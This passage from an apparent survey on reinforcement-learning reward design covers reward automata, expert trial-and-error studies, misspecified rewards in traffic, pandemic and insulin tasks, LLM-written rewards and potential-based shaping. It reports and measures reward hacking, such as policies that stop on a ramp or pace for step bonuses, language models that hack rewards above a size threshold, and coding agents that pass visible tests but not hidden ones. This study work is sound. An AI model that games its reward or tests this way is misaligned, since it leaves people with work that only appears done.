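Even with a correct formula, the reward can be wrong if the program that detects events makes mistakes. Suppose a sensor wrongly reports coffee on 5% of steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one false report is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$, and a false report moves the automaton to the "has coffee" stage while the robot is empty-handed. Parac and colleagues therefore give the robot a probability for each stage instead of a single stage. Their method also learns the reward machine from unreliable reports, and it performed about as well as methods that were given a handwritten one.

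Automatic repair helps with some faults. AutoSpec, the method in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (2025), runs when a robot fails to learn a task reliably. It looks for problems such as a target region that is too broad or a missing waypoint, then produces a more detailed formula. Any behaviour that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one, which preserves the original requirements but prevents AutoSpec from relaxing one that was too strict. Because AutoSpec runs only when learning fails, it also doesn't fix a formula that the robot satisfies easily in an unwanted way.

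Bacchiani shows that a robot can satisfy a formula without ever testing one of its clauses. In his example, a robot crosses a frozen lake and must reach a reset square if it ever steps on an activation square. One eight-move route crosses both squares, and another avoids the activation square. Both satisfy the formula, but the second gives no evidence that the robot has learned to reset. To tell the routes apart, Bacchiani asks whether each would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. The second would, so its success didn't depend on the reset clause.

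Bacchiani proves that weakening a clause and training again can mislead us about whether the clause influenced training. A policy that always satisfies the full formula also always satisfies the weaker one, so it is optimal under both rewards. Any difference between the trained robots may therefore be due to which optimal policy each run happened to find.

Formulas can also be used to test robots whose reward came from another source. *SPECOLA* (2026) describes a tool that checks simulated robots against formulas about details such as the width of the gripper or periods when the robot freezes. The tool also computes the margin by which a robot met each requirement, which can distinguish policies with the same success rate. Its tests gave reasons to question some of the success rates. Such a check is most informative when its formulas cover things the reward left out.

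## How reward functions are written and tested

Engineers usually write a reward formula, train a robot with it, watch what the robot does and adjust the formula until the behaviour looks right, rather than deriving the reward from theory. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues had found the same habit among researchers working on self-driving cars.

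Two studies have measured how much a reward's results depend on the algorithm, its settings and the strength of the learner.

### Rewards that suit only one algorithm

Booth and colleagues used a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

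They let each number in the reward function take nine values and dropped the combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 reward functions. For each one, they trained ten Q-learning agents and added up the true score over all of training, then ranked the reward functions by that score. They changed one setting, ranked them again, and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones.

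| What changed | Number of rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, PPO to DDQN (a version of DQN) | 107 | −0.04 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C (another actor-critic method) | 107 | 0.25 |

A tau of 0.07 means only about 53 or 54 of every 100 pairs of rewards keep their order. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it were fed for about 24% of training steps with a discount factor of 0.8, and about 3% with 0.99.

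Some of this disagreement has little to do with learning, because many of the 5,196 rewards didn't describe the task correctly and a new discount factor can change which policy is best. The 107 rewards are better evidence because experts wrote them by hand and all were correct on at least the easy maps. Among these, the best reward for both PPO and A2C was the true score with no guidance added.

Thirty experts, mostly PhD students, wrote the rewards. They had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings. The available algorithms could all learn from the true score, but 97% of participants added guidance anyway. Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards with value iteration, which recalculates the value of every state until the values stop changing and so finds the best policy for a given reward without trial and error. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83%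 of the rewards led to a policy as good as the best possible one, but only 47% did when they were in opposite corners.

The usual mistake was to score each situation by how good it seemed, without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for both hungry and thirsty. The ranking is sensible enough, but the values can make eating a worse choice than staying at the water. If the food is nine steps from the water, the agent earns 0.3 on each step there, 1 on each of about ten steps of eating, and −1 on each of the nine steps back, when it is thirsty and soon hungry again. The trip earns 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, even without counting the risk of getting thirsty on the way to the food. The agent never eats because it can earn about 0.3 per step by staying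 at the water and drinking forever.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68%) overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tried and abandoned one that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031. The comparison left out the participants' own algorithms and settings, so some of the 15 may have chosen a poor reward rather than overfitted.

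One recommendation is to write two reward functions. The first defines the task and stays fixed so that engineers can use it to compare policies. The second aids training, and engineers tune it as they would a learning rate.

### What stronger learners do with a flawed reward

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept each flawed reward fixed and made the learner stronger. They built nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling self-driving cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, playing the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. For each, they trained networks that varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000 and measured a separate true reward.

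| Task | Flaw in the training reward | True reward fell as networks grew | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives health too little weight | No | No |
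| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too little | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Counts health risk but not expense | Yes | No |

In the average-speed example, self-driving cars had to merge onto a busy highway. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows to 18 metres per second, the average speed is 18. If it stays on the ramp and the others continue at 20, the average is 400/21, or about 19, so the car earns more reward by never merging.

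An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have approved this reward. The drop was also abrupt, so extending the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted it.

Enlarging the network was one of several ways to make the learner stronger. In the traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the training reward about the same but lowered the true reward. Better infection data had a similar but slight effect in the pandemic task. In Riverraid, the reward that penalised jerky movement too little had seemed harmless with larger networks, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell.

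A positive correlation between the two rewards doesn't rule out the problem. Pan and colleagues found one in most cases, including cases where training harmed the true reward. They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted smaller policy. On at least one task, each of their three detectors ranked a bad policy above an acceptable one more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

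Not every case in the table is clearly a failure. The larger insulin policies did reduce the patient's health risk, which is what they were rewarded for. They count as worse only because the true reward measures the total cost of treatment.

Later results from language models are mixed. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) also reports a threshold, with reward hacking appearing only above a certain model size in one environment. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend among coding agents. Nearly all the agents did well on visible tests, and the stronger agents' scores fell less on hidden tests, although even the strongest agents' scores fell somewhat. A likely reason for the difference is that coding agents are given a description of what the program should do, which stronger models interpret better, while a traffic policy trained from scratch has no information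 about the task's goal except its reward.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the trial and error in designing reward functions. Later systems have followed the design of Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues presented in 2024. The model reads a description of the task and the simulator's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains a policy on each one, measures how well each policy does the task, and gives the model the best reward function along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training. The model then writes a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

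*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one such round, in which a simulated arm had to press a button. The model wrote eight reward functions, all of which ran without errors. The policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%.

When an engineer tests eight reward functions and keeps the one with the highest success rate, that score is partly due to luck. If all eight were equally good and success rates varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the top one would still score about 21 points above the average. The engineer should therefore retrain with the winning reward function on new seeds before trusting its score.

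The same paper compares six published methods with equal amounts of training. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, and no other method was consistently ahead. Later rounds helped less and less, probably because the model was mostly adjusting the weights of terms it had already written. Of 30 design choices tested separately, only four clearly helped, all of them simple, such as giving the model a summary of the feedback.

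This loop doesn't guarantee that the policy with the highest reward does the task. Most of the methods also use the benchmark's score to choose rewards, so the score is no longer an independent check. When two of the paper's authors watched the policies, their ratings of task completion agreed well with the benchmark for the robot arms (a correlation of 0.78) but poorly for simulated humanoids (0.26). Nine of 67 humanoid policies earned at least 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that hopped backwards scored about as well. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, although at one point it pressed on the simulated arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

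*When LLM Reward Design Fails* examines why generated rewards go wrong in MiniGrid. The most common faults were misreading the simulator's interface and rewarding routine steps too heavily. One reward for a task with a key and a locked door gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and finished the task about 5% of the time. At the same rate on the lava grid, an agent that walked in a tiny square, turning after every step forward, would collect 3.24 in 324 actions, while reaching the goal earns 1.

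The proposed remedy is to train briefly, diagnose the fault and prompt the model for a correction. For example, if the average reward is above 0.5 but the success rate is below 20%, the program sends the model a warning about possible reward hacking. The table shows success rates over the last 100 training episodes, averaged over ten seeds.

| Task | Sparse reward | One generated reward | After diagnosis and revision | Hand-written reward |
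|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, 8×8 grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Gap in lava, 5×5 grid | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the lava task, which resembles the example in the first section, the generated rewards did worse than no guidance. The gains were large in the two tasks with keys, but diagnosis may have contributed little to them. The revised rewards came from a prompt that also listed common mistakes. When the model got equally good instructions from the start, revision made no statistically clear difference for any of three language models on either key task. Writing two rewards and revising the better one, with the same number of model calls and training episodes, worked about as well.

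The warning can also be wrong. Simulated runners have no finish line, so their success rate was always zero and the program reported reward hacking every time. In response, the model removed parts of the reward that worked.

### Potentials from a model's judgement

A generated reward can change which policy is best, but a generated potential avoids this if the program handles changing potentials and episode endings correctly. Several 2026 projects therefore use a model to estimate how close the robot is to finishing, and treat that estimate as a potential.

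*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* shows a vision-language model two camera images and asks which is closer to the goal. A second network learns a score $r(s)$ for each image, so that the chance of preferring image $i$ to image $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{r(i)}}{e^{r(i)} + e^{r(j)}}.$$

The program maps this score to a range from 0 to 0.9 and uses the result as the potential, so the potential stays below the goal reward of 1.

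The model answered correctly only 48% to 75% of the time, depending on the task, and on one group of tasks it chose the second image at least 80% of the time. The researchers judged the policies by their return under the original sparse reward, over five runs per task. The potential sped up learning on all five main tasks, but adding the same kind of score directly to the sparse reward interfered with learning on three of them.

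The researchers then replaced the model with a program that deliberately gave wrong answers. When every answer was wrong, robots learning to open a door started more slowly than with the sparse reward alone. The robots still learned the task and eventually did better than with the sparse reward alone, perhaps because the bad guidance made them explore more. This is good evidence that errors in the potential do limited damage, at least on a task that ordinary exploration can solve.

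In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model divides the task into subgoals and scores the robot's progress towards the current one. The paper proves that even badly wrong scores leave the best policy unchanged, and confirms this by comparing all four deterministic policies in a three-state example. But the published formula,

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s', g) - \Phi(s, g),$$

uses the same subgoal $g$ in both terms, and the proof overlooks what happens when the subgoal changes. Suppose the robot picks up a key, which raises its score for "get the key" to 1. The next subgoal is "open the door", for which its score is 0.2. The next step subtracts 0.2 instead of 1, so the robot keeps 0.8 for picking up the key. This is an ordinary milestone bonus, and it can change which policy is best. Using the new subgoal in the first term would restore the cancellation.

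The paper doesn't claim that its guidance speeds up learning. It tested the planner separately on 20 MiniGrid tasks. The plans covered 54.8% of the human-written subgoals, and each plan added about five unnecessary ones.

In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) ask GPT-4o to write the progress function as code before training starts. Their system, PRM4RL, uses this function as a potential and adds a bonus for success, so the usual guarantee for potential-based rewards applies if the program handles episode endings correctly. They measured success rate with five seeds per task. On two difficult robot-arm tasks, PRM4RL reached nearly 100%, while the earlier methods stayed below 15%. The guarantee doesn't explain that gain, since it would also hold for a useless progress function.

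Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Zero*, also start from a potential, which measures how well the scene matches a written description of the goal. They then add a completion bonus:

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(k(\Phi - \tau)\big)\,(1 + \Delta\Phi),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth switch from 0 to 1 and $\Delta\Phi$ is any increase in the potential since the last step. This bonus isn't a difference of potentials, so the guarantee no longer applies. With their default settings ($\beta = 0.5$, $k = 10$, $\tau = 0.7$), a robot that stands still at a potential of 0.8 earns about 0.37 per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ that is worth 37 if it stays forever, so a success reward that ends the episode would have to be larger than 37 to make finishing worthwhile.

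In recorded successful attempts, the potential rose between consecutive stages of the task 72% of the time. Adding the full reward to a hand-written dense reward made PPO learn faster and succeed more often. So lingering evidently didn't ruin those tasks, but the formula doesn't rule it out.

### Testing a reward on the lava grid

An engineer can catch many of these faults before training by writing down a few good and bad routes and calculating the reward each would earn. Knox and colleagues' checks for driving rewards begin in much the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turns this idea into a measure of how closely a reward agrees with a person's preferences between sets of routes. Some automatic methods also screen generated rewards by checking that they rank successful attempts above failed ones.

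Five routes are enough for a useful test of a reward function on the fixed map with lava in column 4 and a gap at row 5. The table lists them from best to worst, as most people would rank them. It assumes that lava ends the episode, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and time runs out after 324 steps. The last column uses a reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for lava, plus potential-based shaping. The potential is computed from the straight-line distance and is 0 wherever an episode ends.

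| Route | Goal reward | Minimum-time reward | Step-closer reward | Goal, lava penalty and potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest safe route, 15 actions | 0.87 | −14.0 | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| 20 useless turns, then the safe route | 0.71 | −29.7 | 1.47 | 1.71 |
| Turning on the spot until time runs out | 0 | −96.1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Pacing between (3,7) and (2,7) until time runs out | 0 | −96.1 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
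| Straight into the lava | 0 | −3.0 | 0.21 | 0.02 |

The table shows the known faults of the minimum-time reward, which ranks the quickest death first, and the step-closer reward, which ranks pacing first. The goal reward gives death and delay the same score. Only the last column puts all five in an acceptable order, with the two harmless failures tied.

This calculation has to use the same discount factor as training. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the safe route earns 0.75 under the step-closer reward and pacing earns 0.44, so the reward would pass. If an engineer later raised $\gamma$ to 0.99, the fault would return.

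A list of routes covers only behaviour that someone thought of. On a grid with 172 states, the engineer can use value iteration to find the highest-return policy, as Booth and colleagues did, and then watch what it does. For a real robot, a rough grid model of the building may still expose a policy that loops or crashes to earn more reward. The map should vary too, since many of the experts' rewards worked only when food and water were close together. On the lava grid, the engineer can move the gap to every row and the lava to other columns. The test should also include maps that look easy. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), a nearly empty road with two other vehicles exposed a reward that made a self-driving car crash.

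The engineer then trains the robot and measures its success with something that isn't part of the reward. For the lava grid, the program should record arrivals, deaths, timeouts and the number of steps, on maps that the robot hasn't trained on. If the engineer uses these results to choose between rewards, the final test needs another set of maps. It also needs enough episodes, because a robot that never touches lava in 100 episodes could still have a death rate of almost 3%. It takes about 600 episodes without a death to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.5%.

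Even a crude alarm for high reward with low success would have flagged the robots that Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained with the step-closer bonus. A robot halfway through learning a hard task can set off the same alarm, so a person should watch the robot before changing the reward.

The last step is to train again under different conditions, with several seeds each time. If the engineer developed the reward with PPO, a version of Q-learning is a good second algorithm. A larger network, a wider field of view and several times as much training would show whether a stronger learner finds something the first one missed. The sudden drops that Pan and colleagues found are a reason to test beyond the size and training time planned for the real robot, and to repeat the test whenever either increases. If arrivals fall or deaths rise while the reward keeps rising, the robot has found a route that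 belongs in the table. The engineer can add it and score the next reward against it before training.
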